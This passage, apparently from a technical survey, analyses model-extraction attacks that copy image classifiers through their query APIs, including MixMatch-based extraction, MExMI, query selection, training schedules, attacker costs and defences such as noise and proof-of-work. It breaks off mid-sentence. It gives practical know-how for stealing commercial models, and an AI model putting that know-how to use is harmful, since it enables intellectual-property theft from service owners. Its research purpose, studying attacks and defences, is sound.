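If the victim's answer is $(0.99, 0.008, 0.002)$, the soft and hard labels are practically the same. Such answers are common on images that the victim trained on, because training makes a network more confident on them. Raising the softmax temperature can increase the small probabilities, as Hinton and colleagues did in distillation.

It is unclear which kind of label the original MixMatch extraction used, because Jagielski and colleagues do not specify it in their description of the runs. Their table of extraction attacks lists probabilities as the output that their learning attack relies on, but that one entry covers both the ImageNet and the MixMatch experiments. For ImageNet, they state that the victim returned scores and that they trained at a temperature of 1.5. They also write that limiting the information in each answer weakens MixMatch extraction,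 which makes most sense if the attack used probabilities.

Two later papers describe the attack differently. Sanyal, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto-Secure Machine Learning (PSML)*, write that the attacker receives only the class label. Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, also list labels as the victim's output and call them sufficient for this attack. Their account has some authority because Nicolas Papernot co-wrote both their paper and the original. But both groups may be describing how they ran the attack themselves, so the papers do not settle the question.

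Whether the victim returned soft or hard labels probably made little difference to the original results, since the queries came from the victim's own training set and even its soft labels would have been close to hard ones. Soft labels are also not essential. Sanyal and colleagues, who say they used hard labels, used 4,000 queries to train a surrogate that reached 92.00% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### Choosing which images to query

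The simplest attacker picks its queries at random. Sanyal and colleagues drew them from the victim's training set. Dziedzic and colleagues drew them from the test set, so that the MixMatch attacker would have no more access to training data than the other attackers in their comparison.

Active learning tries to do better, and it usually works in rounds. The attacker trains a surrogate on the answers so far, uses it to choose the next images, queries them, and trains again. Dziedzic and colleagues describe four rules for choosing:

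- *Entropy* picks the images with the highest $-\sum_i r_i \ln r_i$, where $r_i$ is the surrogate's probability for class $i$. This measures how evenly the prediction spreads over all the classes.
- *Gap* picks the images with the smallest difference between the two most likely classes.
- *Greedy k-centre* picks images that cover the pool, so that no image is far from the nearest labelled one.
- *DeepFool* picks the images that need the smallest alteration to change the surrogate's answer. The attacker sends in the unaltered image.

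These rules can select different photographs. The surrogate's average prediction for the animal behind the sofa was $(0.55, 0.25, 0.20)$, which has an entropy of about 1.00 and a gap of 0.30. A photograph with the prediction $(0.50, 0.49, 0.01)$ has a lower entropy, about 0.74, but a gap of only 0.01. The entropy rule would send in the sofa photograph first, and the gap rule the other one.

Active learning seems to add little to MixMatch extraction. Dziedzic and colleagues tried it and report a "negligible effect" on the surrogate's accuracy, without giving figures. They do not explain why, but the way MixMatch learns suggests a reason. The unlabelled pool already helps to place the boundaries, and the victim's labels are needed mainly to establish which class each dense region belongs to. An image of a typical cat does that better than one of an animal halfway between cat and dog, but the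 entropy, gap and DeepFool rules tend to select the borderline images. The victim is also most likely to mislabel those. This should affect greedy k-centre less, because it selects images for coverage.

### MExMI: looking for the victim's training images

In *MExMI*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2022) instead choose queries by whether an image was in the victim's training data. They first trained a victim on half of the CIFAR-10 training images and copied it with an existing active-learning method. The surrogate reached 92.30% fidelity when the attacker's pool was that half and 90.32% when it was the other half. An attacker who could recognise the victim's training images in a mixed pool should therefore get a better copy.

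Recognising them is the task of membership inference. It is possible because a network tends to give more confident predictions on images it trained on. MExMI alternates between membership inference and extraction, so that each improves the other. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the pool held 150,000 images: the victim's 50,000 training images, plus 100,000 from a small-format version of ImageNet. The attacker spent 16,000 queries in eight rounds of 2,000, starting with an initial set of images. In each later round:

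1. A filter removes pool images that do not look like the victim's training data. It examines the surrogate's predictions instead of the victim's, so it uses no queries.
2. An active-learning rule picks 2,000 of the remaining images, and the victim labels them with full probabilities.
3. A second filter examines those probabilities. Images that it judges to be training images get five times the weight of the others in the loss.
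4. The attacker trains the surrogate on all the weighted answers collected so far.

After the last round, the attacker runs membership inference on the whole pool again. The images it identifies as training data become the unlabelled pool for a final stage of MixMatch, and the queried images become the labelled set. At best, 84.13% of the images that MExMI identified were training images, compared with a third of the images in the original pool.

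The victim was a large network with an accuracy of 96.10%. For comparison, Xiao and colleagues used *ActiveThief*, an earlier extraction method that applies active learning to public images. The surrogate's fidelity after 16,000 queries was:

| Selection rule | Active learning alone | With both filters | With filters and MixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 84.65% | 89.10% | 92.41% |
| Greedy k-centre | 86.26% | 90.16% | 94.06% |
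| DeepFool | 82.93% | 90.14% | 94.07% |

MixMatch added between 3.3 and 3.9 points. In the best run, which gave the headline 94.07%, the whole method gained 11.14 points over active learning alone, 7.21 from the filters and 3.93 from MixMatch. The filters also worked better together than separately. With DeepFool, the first filter alone added 3.24 points and the second alone added 1.64.

Xiao and colleagues intended the MixMatch stage to improve only accuracy, and expected that training on guessed labels might make the surrogate behave less like the victim. In the experiments, fidelity rose about as much as accuracy. They attribute this to the surrogate's accuracy moving closer to the victim's. When a victim is right 96% of the time, a surrogate that corrects its own mistakes will usually come to agree with it.

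The gain depended on finding the victim's training images in the pool. When the pool contained none, MixMatch added only 1.7 points, and fidelity ended at 79.11%. The gain was also small in a test on a commercial service. Xiao and colleagues trained a house-number classifier on ModelArts, Huawei's cloud platform, without access to the network's architecture, and then copied it with 7,000 queries. Fidelity was 90.32% with the MixMatch stage and 89.45% without it.

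MExMI did not reduce the number of queries MixMatch extraction needs. Jagielski and colleagues had already reached 93.99% fidelity on CIFAR-10 with a quarter as many queries as MExMI. However, their victim was smaller and their pool contained only the victim's training images, whereas the attacker in Xiao and colleagues' MExMI experiment had to find those images among twice as many unrelated ones.

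### Returning less, or returning something altered

The victim's owner can change the answers that the attacker uses as labels. Jagielski and colleagues divide defences into those that limit what each answer reveals and those that try to distinguish attackers from honest users by their queries. They expect limiting the answers to weaken MixMatch extraction, but they expect the attack to escape detection because it does not adapt its queries to earlier answers. A random selection of ordinary photographs looks much like a customer's normal traffic.

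The mildest limit is to return fewer scores, and the evidence shows that this gives little protection. Jagielski and colleagues tested it on their ImageNet victim, which has a thousand classes, by returning only the five highest probabilities. With a tenth of the images and the larger network, the surrogate's top-five accuracy was 85.00%, compared with 84.81% when it had all thousand probabilities. The other 995 probabilities are usually tiny, so leaving them out removes little information. This test used conventional training. A second test, which used a semi-supervised method other than MixMatch, also gave nearly equal results, 86.11% and 86.17%.

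A stricter limit has more effect. Xiao and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 extraction with a victim that returned only its top class and the score for it. Fidelity fell from 94.07% to 91.00% for the full method, which includes MixMatch, and from 90.14% to 85.60% without the MixMatch stage. MixMatch therefore made up for part of the information the owner withheld. Poorer training labels cannot account for the whole fall, because the second filter in MExMI also relies on the victim's probabilities.

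If the owner returns only the class name, the attacker gets only hard labels, but the results of Sanyal and colleagues suggest that MixMatch extraction still works well. Honest customers also lose the scores, so a customer who sends uncertain cases to a human reviewer, for example, could no longer tell which cases are uncertain.

Other defences return an altered answer. Dziedzic and colleagues describe several, though they did not test them against MixMatch:

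- Lee and colleagues (2019) distort the probabilities but keep the most likely class the same. This makes soft labels misleading and leaves hard labels as they were, so it should do little against an attack that needs only the class.
- Orekondy and colleagues (2020) choose the distortion so that it disrupts the training of the copy. Calculating it is expensive for the owner.
- Kariyappa and Qureshi (2020) give wrong or misleading answers to inputs unlike those the classifier was built for. In the MixMatch experiments, the attacker's images were of exactly the kind the victim was built for, so this defence would probably leave most of the answers alone.

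Each of these defenses can harm honest users. They may receive distorted probabilities, or false answers if the owner's system misclassifies an unusual photograph as an attack.

### Answers from several models

Some services keep a collection of models and, for each request, pick one that meets the customer's minimum accuracy and maximum response time. An attacker who wants to copy one particular model may therefore receive answers from many different models.

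Sanyal and colleagues tested MixMatch extraction against such a service, using 4,000 queries and twelve models trained on CIFAR-10. They deliberately undertrained the models so that their accuracies varied widely. The attacker wanted to copy the most accurate model within a response-time limit. Limits of 5, 13 and 21 milliseconds made the victim a small, medium and large network, respectively. An attacker who specified only the time limit got answers from a random mix of the victim and weaker models. With these mixed answers, the surrogate's accuracy against the large victim was 81.04%, compared with 92.00% when the victim gave all the answers.

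This attacker's surrogate was more accurate with 2,000 queries than with 4,000, which Sanyal and colleagues attribute to the many labels that came from very inaccurate models. MixMatch keeps all queried labels fixed, including these, and uses what the surrogate learns from them to guess labels for the rest of the pool.

The protection is weak against a more careful attacker. Sanyal and colleagues showed that 411 of the 4,000 queries were enough to learn the accuracy and speed of every model the service chooses from. The attacker could then state requirements in the remaining queries that only the victim met. To counter this, they proposed a defence that adds random noise to the customer's stated requirements before the service picks a model, but leaves the chosen model's answer unchanged.

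A parameter $\varepsilon$ sets the amount of noise, and a lower value means more of it. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the required accuracy shifted by an average of 2 percentage points at $\varepsilon = 50$ and 10 points at $\varepsilon = 10$. The service also refused to return an answer if the noise had led it to a model slower than the customer's limit. The surrogates' accuracy and fidelity were:

| Attack and defence | Small victim | Medium victim | Large victim |
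|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, no noise | 66.29% / 64.20% | 87.52% / 78.01% | 91.35% / 87.13% |
| Targeted, $\varepsilon = 50$ | 65.19% / 60.94% | 85.05% / 77.00% | 90.81% / 86.85% |
| Targeted, $\varepsilon = 10$ | 62.98% / 58.66% | 77.70% / 73.19% | 90.88% / 86.74% |
| Untargeted, no noise | 60.08% / 56.54% | 72.96% / 70.30% | 81.04% / 79.84% |

The defence works best for the medium victim, where the strongest noise lowered the surrogate's accuracy by 9.8 points and its fidelity by 4.8. For the large victim, it lowered each by less than half a point. The models that replace a large victim after a moderate shift are nearly as accurate as the victim, so the attacker still collects good labels. Sanyal and colleagues also argue that if two models are each right on at least 90% of the test images, both are right on at least $0.9 + 0.9 - 1 = 80\%$ of them, and so agree on those images. A defence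 that leaves the surrogate that accurate therefore cannot push fidelity below 80%.

Wrong labels seem to hurt the attacker more than missing ones. For the medium victim at $\varepsilon = 50$, the service answered only about 2,010 of the attacker's 3,130 labelling requests, and the surrogate trained on those labels reached 85.05% accuracy. At $\varepsilon = 10$ the attacker received about 3,080 labels, but more of them came from weaker models, and the surrogate reached only 77.70%.

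The service adds noise to every request, so the defense also affects honest customers. Sanyal and colleagues measure this effect with *goodput*, the share of requests for which the service meets both stated requirements, and treat 80% as acceptable. For the medium victim, they recommend $\varepsilon = 50$, which keeps goodput above 80%. At that setting, the surrogate loses only 2.5 points of accuracy and 1.0 of fidelity. It loses more at $\varepsilon = 10$, the strongest protection in the table, but goodput is lower there than at the recommended setting.

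### A computational price for each answer

The owner can also leave the answers unchanged but make users do more computation to get them. Dziedzic and colleagues require the user's computer to solve a puzzle before it can read an answer. As in bitcoin mining, the computer must find a string that, when appended to one supplied by the service, gives a hash starting with $k$ zero bits. A hash is a fingerprint of its input that nobody can predict without computing it, so the computer has to try about $2^k$ strings on average. Each additional zero bit doubles the work, but the service can check a solution by computing a single hash.

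The difficulty depends on how much the user's queries seem to reveal. Dziedzic and colleagues estimate this with PATE, a private-learning scheme in which many teachers vote on a label. When the teachers agree on an image, the answer reveals little about any one teacher's share of the training data, so the privacy loss is low; it is high when they are divided. The service adds up each user's privacy loss and compares the total with what an honest user would have accumulated after the same number of queries. The required computing time grows exponentially with the difference.

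They measured the time needed to get all the answers, in seconds, before and after adding the puzzles. The last column shows Knockoff, an extraction attack that here queried random images from an unrelated dataset:

| Dataset | Honest user | MixMatch attacker | Knockoff attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 73.6 → 83.9 | 58.9 → 67.1 | 73.6 → 21,283 |
| SVHN | 833.3 → 859.4 | 277.8 → 286.3 | 833.3 → 33,413 |
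| CIFAR-10 | 148.3 → 182.4 | 131.8 → 163 | 148.3 → 23,921 |

Knockoff took 40 to 290 times as long as before. The MixMatch attacker's 8,000 queries on each dataset took 14% longer on MNIST, 3% longer on SVHN and 24% (31 seconds) longer on CIFAR-10, almost exactly the same increases as for an honest user. The teachers agree about as often on the MixMatch attacker's images as on an honest user's, because both send ordinary images of the kind the classifier was built for. On MNIST, the privacy cost per query was about 0.26 for each of them and 0.53 for Knockoff.

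Dziedzic and colleagues designed the defence to at most double an honest user's time, an increase they acknowledge is not negligible. Making the puzzles hard enough to stop a MixMatch attacker would make them equally hard for customers. Raising the price would also burden customers, and large customers would pay much more than an attacker who needs few answers. If the company in the running example raised its price tenfold, to a dollar an answer, the attacker would pay 250 dollars for 250 labels, while an honest customer with 50,000 photographs to classify would pay 50,000 dollars.

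## How long the surrogate is trained, and why

Sanyal and colleagues gave their attacker a budget of 4,000 queries and then trained the surrogate for 1,024 epochs in every experiment, on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. An *epoch* usually means one pass through the training data. In MixMatch this is ambiguous because each batch takes equal numbers of images from a small labelled set and a much larger unlabelled pool, so a pass through the pool takes far longer than a pass through the labelled set.

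### What an epoch means here

In *MixMatch pytorch*, an unofficial version of the method, Qing Yu (2019) defines an epoch as 1,024 batches, whatever the size of either set. Each batch has 64 labelled and 64 unlabelled images, and when the program reaches the end of a set it reshuffles it and starts again. The default run lasts 1,024 of these epochs, which gives

$$1{,}024 \times 1{,}024 = 2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576 \text{ steps}$$

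$$2^{20} \times 64 = 2^{26} = 67{,}108{,}864 \text{ labelled samples}$$

A sample here is one draw of an image, so the same photograph counts again each time it comes up.

Berthelot and colleagues, who invented MixMatch, published figures that agree with this. Their code for ReMixMatch, the follow-up method, sets a run to $2^{26}$ samples in batches of 64. Their MixMatch paper describes saving a *checkpoint*, a copy of the parameters, every $2^{16}$ samples. A run of $2^{26}$ samples has 1,024 of these intervals, so one of Yu's epochs is the interval between two consecutive checkpoints.

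Sanyal and colleagues do not define the word. With 4,000 queried images, 46,000 others and batches of 64, their 1,024 epochs could mean three quite different amounts of training:

| One epoch is | Steps in 1,024 epochs | Draws of each queried image |
|---|---|---|
| one pass over the queried images | 64,000 | 1,024 |
| one pass over the unlabelled pool | 736,000 | about 11,800 |
| 65,536 samples | 1,048,576 | about 16,800 |

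The last is the most likely, since 1,024 is an odd number to choose otherwise and matches the MixMatch convention exactly.

In the running example, a run of this length uses each of the 250 queried photographs about 268,000 times. It uses each of the other 49,750 about 1,350 times, in two altered versions each time. At every step the surrogate first classifies 128 altered images to produce the guessed labels, then trains on 192 blended images, for a total of about 201 million blended images over the whole run. Ordinary training for 200 passes over the same 50,000 photographs would use 10 million images.

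### Why the surrogate does not simply memorise 250 answers

A network trained on the same 250 images hundreds of thousands of times could memorize them and still classify other images badly. The shifts and flips do little to prevent this on their own. Yu's code adds a four-pixel border to each 32-by-32 photograph, cuts out a 32-by-32 square at one of 64 positions, and mirrors the result half the time. That gives 128 versions of each photograph, and each version would be used about 2,100 times over a full run.

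MixUp adds far more variety. It blends each labelled photograph with a random partner at a random weight, so the surrogate is almost never trained on the same blend twice. However, at $\alpha = 0.75$ the partner contributes less than 1% of the image about 5% of the time, so each labelled photograph still appears almost unmixed about 13,000 times. The surrogate can therefore memorise the victim's 250 answers, and it probably does.

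Memorising the queried photographs is mostly harmless for the attacker, because the surrogate should give the victim's answer on them anyway. Memorisation does damage when a network relies on incidental details, such as the pattern of one cushion, and has learned nothing that helps it classify new images. In MixMatch, two thirds of the blends in every batch consist mainly of an unlabelled photograph, and incidental details of the 250 queried photographs don't help the surrogate match its targets on those blends.

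*Weight decay* also works against memorisation. It shrinks every parameter by a tiny fraction at each step, so a parameter keeps its size only if training keeps restoring it. In Yu's code the fraction is 0.00004, which halves a parameter that training doesn't restore in about 17,000 steps. Berthelot and colleagues' paper gives a rate of 0.0004, which would halve it in about 1,700 steps, and both periods are short compared with a million steps.

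Training also takes long because the targets change. Each photograph in the pool gets a new guessed label every time it comes up, so the one of the half-hidden animal behind the sofa gets about 1,350 guesses over the run. Early on, the surrogate probably guesses correctly only for photographs that closely resemble one of the 250 labelled ones. Those photographs then act as extra training examples, which help it label others that resemble them. If the surrogate learns the classes this way, it needs many passes through the pool, especially when there are few labels.

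More training steps reuse the victim's existing answers and the surrogate's own guessed labels, neither of which contains new information about the victim. The guesses may not improve with a longer run, because the surrogate can also keep reinforcing its own mistakes, a problem known as confirmation bias.

Even so, very long training on 250 labels doesn't ruin the network. Berthelot and colleagues report an average accuracy of 88.92% on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, measured at the end of the run, after any memorising has happened. We can't tell from that figure alone whether a run half as long would have done as well.

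### The weight on guessed labels rises gradually

At the start the surrogate's parameters are random and so are its guesses. Berthelot and colleagues therefore start the weight on the unlabelled loss at zero and raise it in a straight line over the first 16,000 steps. For CIFAR-10, where the full weight is 75, the weight at step $t$ is

$$\lambda_{\mathcal{U}}(t) = 75 \times \min\left(1, \frac{t}{16{,}000}\right)$$

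MixMatch calls this ramp common practice and cites Tarvainen and Valpola's Mean Teacher. In the ReMixMatch code, the same ramp lasts $2^{20}$ samples, or 16,384 steps.

In the running example, the weight after 1,000 steps is 4.7. By then the surrogate has seen each of the 250 queried photographs about 256 times and the average unlabelled photograph about 1.3 times, so it has learned something from the victim's answers before its own guesses have much influence on training. The ramp should help against confirmation bias at this stage, since errors early in training do the most harm. By the end of the ramp, the surrogate has seen each queried photograph about 4,100 times and each unlabelled one about 21 times.

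The ramp takes only 1.5% of a full run. The surrogate trains at full weight for the remaining million or so steps, so the ramp can't be the reason for the long schedule.

Yu's version departs from the paper here. It raises the weight over the entire run, so that at step 16,000 the weight is about 1.1 instead of 75, and it reaches half its full value only at epoch 512. These are the accuracies that Yu lists for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 with true labels:

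| Labels | Berthelot and colleagues (five runs) | Yu (one run) |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 88.92% ± 0.87 | 88.71% |
| 500 | 90.35% ± 0.94 | 88.96% |
| 1,000 | 92.25% ± 0.32 | 90.52% |
| 2,000 | 92.97% ± 0.15 | 92.23% |
| 4,000 | 93.76% ± 0.06 | 93.52% |

At 250 labels, the slower ramp made no visible difference. At 1,000 labels, Yu's result is 1.7 points lower, well outside the spread of the original runs, but the ramp may not be the cause. Yu's code also uses one random mixing weight for a whole batch, while the paper's formula draws one for each pair. Yu's results also come from one run per setting, so chance could have affected them considerably. The comparison shows little more than that MixMatch tolerates a very slow ramp.

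Yu's code spreads the ramp over the full number of epochs, so cutting training from 1,024 epochs to 256 also makes the weight rise four times as fast. A fair test of training length would have to keep the ramp fixed, as the ReMixMatch code does by default.

### Averaged parameters instead of a falling learning rate

The *learning rate* determines how far each step moves the parameters. Because every step depends on a random batch, the parameters keep jumping about even once they are close to a good solution. The usual remedy is to lower the learning rate towards the end of training so that the jumps shrink. Berthelot and colleagues dropped that part of the standard procedure. They instead evaluate a running average of the parameters:

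$$\bar\theta_t = 0.999\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + 0.001\,\theta_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the set of parameters after step $t$ and $\bar\theta_t$ is the average. Jumps in opposite directions largely cancel. The parameters from $k$ steps ago have a weight of $0.001 \times 0.999^k$, which halves about every 693 steps. Roughly 64% of the average therefore comes from the latest epoch of 1,024 steps, and less than 1% from anything more than five epochs old. In a run of 1,024 epochs, the final average reflects the surrogate's recent parameters and keeps almost no trace of its early mistakes.

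Yu's code computes the guessed labels from the current parameters and uses the averaged copy only to measure accuracy, whereas Mean Teacher uses its averaged copy in training.

A constant learning rate with averaged weights suits a long run whose best length isn't known beforehand, because the attacker can stop at any checkpoint and have a usable surrogate. A falling learning rate requires choosing the length in advance. If training stops early, the rate is still high, and training past the planned end changes almost nothing. The constant rate also lets the surrogate keep changing late in training, when its guessed labels may still be improving.

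### Measuring accuracy at the end of the run

Accuracy still varies from one checkpoint to the next. Berthelot and colleagues report the median error of the last 20 checkpoints, which cover the final 20,480 steps, or 2% of a full run. One unusually good or bad checkpoint hardly changes this median. Yu takes the mean of the last 20 instead, which an outlier can shift a little.

Picking the checkpoint with the best test score would make the method look better than it is, since some checkpoints do well on a particular test set by luck. Picking the one with the lowest error on separate validation images would be fair, and Berthelot and colleagues acknowledge that their simpler rule may give lower accuracy than doing that or averaging checkpoints. But validation images need labels, and an attacker who held back 50 of the 250 answers to choose a checkpoint would lose a fifth of the labelled set.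 With only 50 images, each mistake would also change the measured accuracy by two points. For an attacker with so few answers, the practical choice is to train for a fixed length and take the last averaged copy.

The median accuracy across checkpoints describes how well a method performs, but a median can't be used as a classifier. When comparing extraction results, it therefore matters whether a paper reports the median, the mean, or the accuracy of the last or best checkpoint.

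### Whether extraction needs such a long run

Sanyal and colleagues plot the surrogate's accuracy and fidelity during training for their medium-sized victim, but their discussion compares the attacks and defences by their final values and does not give the epoch at which either measure levels off. Because they also used 1,024 epochs throughout, their results can show how different labels affect the surrogate after a long run but cannot isolate the effect of the run's length.

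There is a reason to expect fidelity to level off before accuracy in that experiment. The medium victim, which was deliberately undertrained, was less than 80% accurate. Wherever one model is right and the other wrong, the two disagree, so if $a_s$ and $a_v$ are the accuracies of surrogate and victim,

$$\text{fidelity} \le 1 - |a_s - a_v|$$

Once the surrogate is more accurate than the victim, each further point of accuracy lowers this ceiling on their agreement by a point. The surrogate did surpass the victim when that victim answered all the queries, finishing at about 89% accuracy, which put the ceiling below 91%. Long training may therefore have kept improving the surrogate's accuracy without bringing its predictions closer to the victim's. When the victim is well trained, the surrogate approaches its accuracy from below, so accuracy and agreement are less likely to diverge.

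The best-known argument for long schedules comes from a paper on ordinary distillation, *Knowledge distillation: A good teacher is patient and consistent* (Beyer et al., 2021). Beyer and colleagues treat distillation as matching one function to another, so the student should give the same output as the teacher on any input, including heavily distorted images. In their experiments on datasets of several sizes, the student always caught up with the teacher, but only after many more epochs than is usual in supervised training. A ResNet-50, a standard image network, eventually matched a much larger ResNet-152x2.

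An attacker can copy the long training that Beyer and colleagues use for distillation, but can hardly afford their consistent labelling. Their teacher labels the same distorted view of an image that the student sees, so it has to give a new answer at every step. They warn that if the teacher labels only one view in advance, distillation inherits the usual problems of supervised training, because strong distortions may make the stored label wrong and weak ones may lead to overfitting. The attacker is in this position, with one stored answer per photograph. Getting the victim's answer for every blended image with a labelled original would take $2^{26}$ queries, or about 6.7 million dollars at ten cents each.

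MixMatch uses substitute labels where it has no answer from the victim. It labels a blend of a cat and a truck with the average of the two images' labels, although the victim might label the blend quite differently. For the unlabelled photographs, the surrogate labels new versions itself, without querying the victim. More training brings the surrogate closer to these substitute labels, so Beyer and colleagues' result that a student trained long enough always matches its teacher doesn't carry over to a victim that answered only 250 queries.

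Later work also questions how general the result is. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) examines patience without augmentation, where it means training the student on a very large number of tokens, the small units of text that language models process. For a student of a given size, distilling from the teacher that suited it best worked as well as supervised training on the same amount of text. With any other teacher, supervised training did better. According to the paper, this is unsurprising if a student is limited only by the set of functions it can represent, because with enough data both kinds of training should lead to the same result.

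That finding is weak evidence against long MixMatch runs, because it concerns a student with abundant teacher-labelled data, which an attacker with a small query budget lacks. An attacker also usually can't choose the teacher or use true labels instead. However, the finding does weaken the broader claim that a long enough run makes distillation better than other training.

Evidence about MixMatch comes mainly from ordinary semi-supervised training with true labels. *mix match*, a small independent reproduction, lists training length among the factors it investigated, along with augmentation and the unlabelled loss. It reached 90.8% on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, about three points below Berthelot and colleagues' result. By default, the code trains for only 200 epochs on 1,000 labels, but the shortfall at 4,000 labels can't be attributed to a shorter schedule, because the pool had only 36,000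 images and the implementation also differed.

The training length of $2^{26}$ samples also does not appear to have been tuned for small labelled sets. Berthelot and colleagues' ReMixMatch code has the same default for a fully supervised network trained with MixUp. On CIFAR-10, that network would be trained on each of its 50,000 labelled images about 1,340 times, compared with about 268,000 times for each image in a labelled set of 250. Using the same generous length throughout makes methods easier to compare, but it does not show how much of the run a particular attacker could skip.

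### Computing time in place of queries

Extra epochs require more computing time but no further queries, because every step runs on the attacker's own machine and reuses answers the attacker already has. The company sees 250 requests whether the surrogate trains for an hour or a month, so a defence that monitors traffic cannot detect or slow this part of the attack.

Suppose the attacker rents a graphics card that costs one dollar an hour and completes ten training steps a second. Both figures are illustrative, and real speeds depend heavily on the network. Sanyal and colleagues, for example, trained a ResNet-50, which is far larger than the 1.5-million-parameter network in Berthelot and colleagues' main experiments. At the assumed speed, a full run takes about 29 hours and costs 29 dollars, slightly more than the 25 dollars for the 250 answers. Together they cost far less than the 5,000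 dollars needed to have all 50,000 photographs labelled.

After one full run, the choice between training longer and buying more answers is closer. Doubling the run's length would cost another 29 dollars, enough to buy 290 more answers. In Berthelot and colleagues' results, going from 250 labels to 500 raised average accuracy by 1.4 points, though the margins of error are almost as large as the gain. The value of a second million steps is unknown, and they would add no new answers from the victim. At ten cents an answer, the attacker would probably do better to buy more answers. If an answer cost ten dollars, or if another few hundred requests risked exposing the attacker, longer training would be the better gamble.

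Each additional training run also adds to the computing bill. Trying four values of $\lambda_{\mathcal{U}}$ takes four runs, which cost about 116 dollars in total. Active learning can cost more, because the attacker trains a new surrogate after each round of queries, and eight full-length rounds would take almost ten days on one card. The attacker could shorten the early rounds, since they use those surrogates only to choose the next images.

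On these assumptions, training also takes far longer than collecting the answers. The puzzle defence of Dziedzic and colleagues added 31 seconds on CIFAR-10, which the attacker would barely notice next to a 29-hour training run.

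## How test fidelity is measured

After training, someone has to check how closely the surrogate matches the victim. Fidelity is a probability, so its value depends on which images one tests. Write $f(x)$ for the victim's class probabilities on image $x$, $s_\theta(x)$ for the surrogate's, and $D$ for a distribution of images. Then

$$F_D = \Pr_{x \sim D}\Big[\arg\max_i f(x)_i = \arg\max_i s_\theta(x)_i\Big]$$

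where $\arg\max$ picks the most likely class. Jagielski and colleagues allow other measures of similarity in their definition, but in their experiments they only check whether the top classes match.

Two models that usually agree on ordinary photographs may agree much less often on photographs that someone has altered to cause errors, so a fidelity figure means little unless it comes with its distribution. *Test fidelity* refers to ordinary images of the kind the victim was built to classify. Nobody can check all of those, so researchers estimate it from $n$ test images:

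$$\hat{F} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\Big[\arg\max_i f(x_j)_i = \arg\max_i s_\theta(x_j)_i\Big]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. The true label does not appear in the formula.

### One comparison per image

For CIFAR-10, researchers normally measure fidelity on the 10,000 test images, which should not be in either model's training data. Including images that either model was trained on would make fidelity look higher than it is on new images.

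The researcher sends each test photograph to the victim once, without shifts, flips or blending, and stores the top class. The researcher then runs the same photographs through each surrogate and counts how often its top class matches the victim's stored answer. The researcher must set the rule for choosing each surrogate's checkpoint before seeing these counts.

Oliynyk and colleagues also advise leaving a dataset's standard test set whole. A surrogate scored on only part of it is hard to compare with surrogates scored on the full set, especially when the differences are small. Dziedzic and colleagues took attack queries from the test set, which is convenient but leaves fewer examples for scoring.

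### What the check would cost an attacker

Researchers usually train the victim themselves, so they need only computing time to get its 10,000 test answers. The attacker in the running example would pay 1,000 dollars for those answers, forty times the price of the 250 training labels. Testing on 250 photographs instead would cost 25 dollars, but the result would have a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

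Commercial prices can be far below the ten cents assumed here. *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists services from Microsoft, Google, Face++ and Clarifai that charge between 0.30 and 1.50 dollars per thousand queries. At those rates, 10,000 test answers cost 3 to 15 dollars, and the attacker may worry more about the company noticing the extra traffic. Zhao and colleagues copied a Clarifai classifier that flags explicit images, and report 95.1% fidelity from 1,800 queries costing 2.16 dollars. That is exactly the price of 1,800 queries at Clarifai's listed rate of 1.20 dollars per thousand, so it probably excludes any further queries needed to measure fidelity.

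If the target model's answers to test inputs help to choose a checkpoint or a setting, they are part of the attack, and Oliynyk and colleagues recommend counting them in the query budget. Answers that a researcher collects only to report a result can be left out, because the attacker would have the same surrogate without them.

Fidelity is practical for an attacker to measure because it needs no true labels. Oliynyk and colleagues note that it may be impossible to measure the surrogate's accuracy on the original task when the target is a commercial service. They also point out that the company running the service may change its model over time. If the model changes between the training queries and the test queries, the measured fidelity compares the surrogate with a model it was not trained to copy.

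### What the two accuracies already determine

In one of Jagielski and colleagues' MixMatch experiments on CIFAR-10, the victim's accuracy was 95.75%, the surrogate's was 93.29%, and the surrogate's fidelity to the victim was 93.99%. These figures summarise five runs, but if we treat them as one surrogate's results on 10,000 photographs, the victim is wrong on 425, the surrogate is wrong on 671, and they disagree on 601.

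The two models' accuracies limit fidelity to between 89.04% and 97.54%, because the models can disagree only on photographs that at least one of them gets wrong. They disagree most often if they never err on the same photograph, which gives $425 + 671 = 1{,}096$ disagreements and the lower bound. They disagree least often if the surrogate repeats all 425 of the victim's errors, with the same wrong class each time. The only disagreements are then the surrogate's other 246 errors, which gives the upper bound.

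With error rates $e_v$ for the victim and $e_s$ for the surrogate, the general rule is

$$1 - (e_v + e_s) \;\le\; F \;\le\; 1 - |e_v - e_s|$$

unless the error rates sum to more than 1, in which case the lower limit is 0. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, gives the same limits in terms of disagreement. Any surrogate with 93.29% accuracy would agree with this victim on at least 89.04% of the test set, even if it had never received one of the victim's answers.

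This makes fidelity a misleading way to rank surrogates that differ in accuracy. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, imagine three independently trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The first can agree with the third on at most 60% of inputs, while the second must agree with it on at least 70%. The second would therefore appear to be the better copy of the third, although neither was trained to copy it.

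### How many of the victim's errors the surrogate copies

Adding the fidelity figure narrows things further. Let $c$ be the share of test images on which both models give the same wrong class, and $d$ the share on which they give different wrong classes. The sum $e_v + e_s$ counts every image that both get wrong twice, so the share that both get right is $1 - e_v - e_s + c + d$. The models agree where both are right or where they make the same error, so

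$$F = 1 - e_v - e_s + 2c + d$$

With the published figures, $2c + d = 0.9399 - 0.8904 = 0.0495$.

The share of copied errors, $c$, is largest when $d = 0$, where it equals 2.475%. Both models can be wrong together only on the 4.25% of images that the victim gets wrong, so $c + d \le 0.0425$. Subtracting this from $2c + d = 0.0495$ gives a lower bound of $c \ge 0.0070$. The surrogate therefore copies the victim's errors on between 0.70% and about 2.5% of the test set, or between 16% and 58% of the victim's errors.

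These are three ways to fill in the 10,000 photographs, all with the published accuracies and fidelity:

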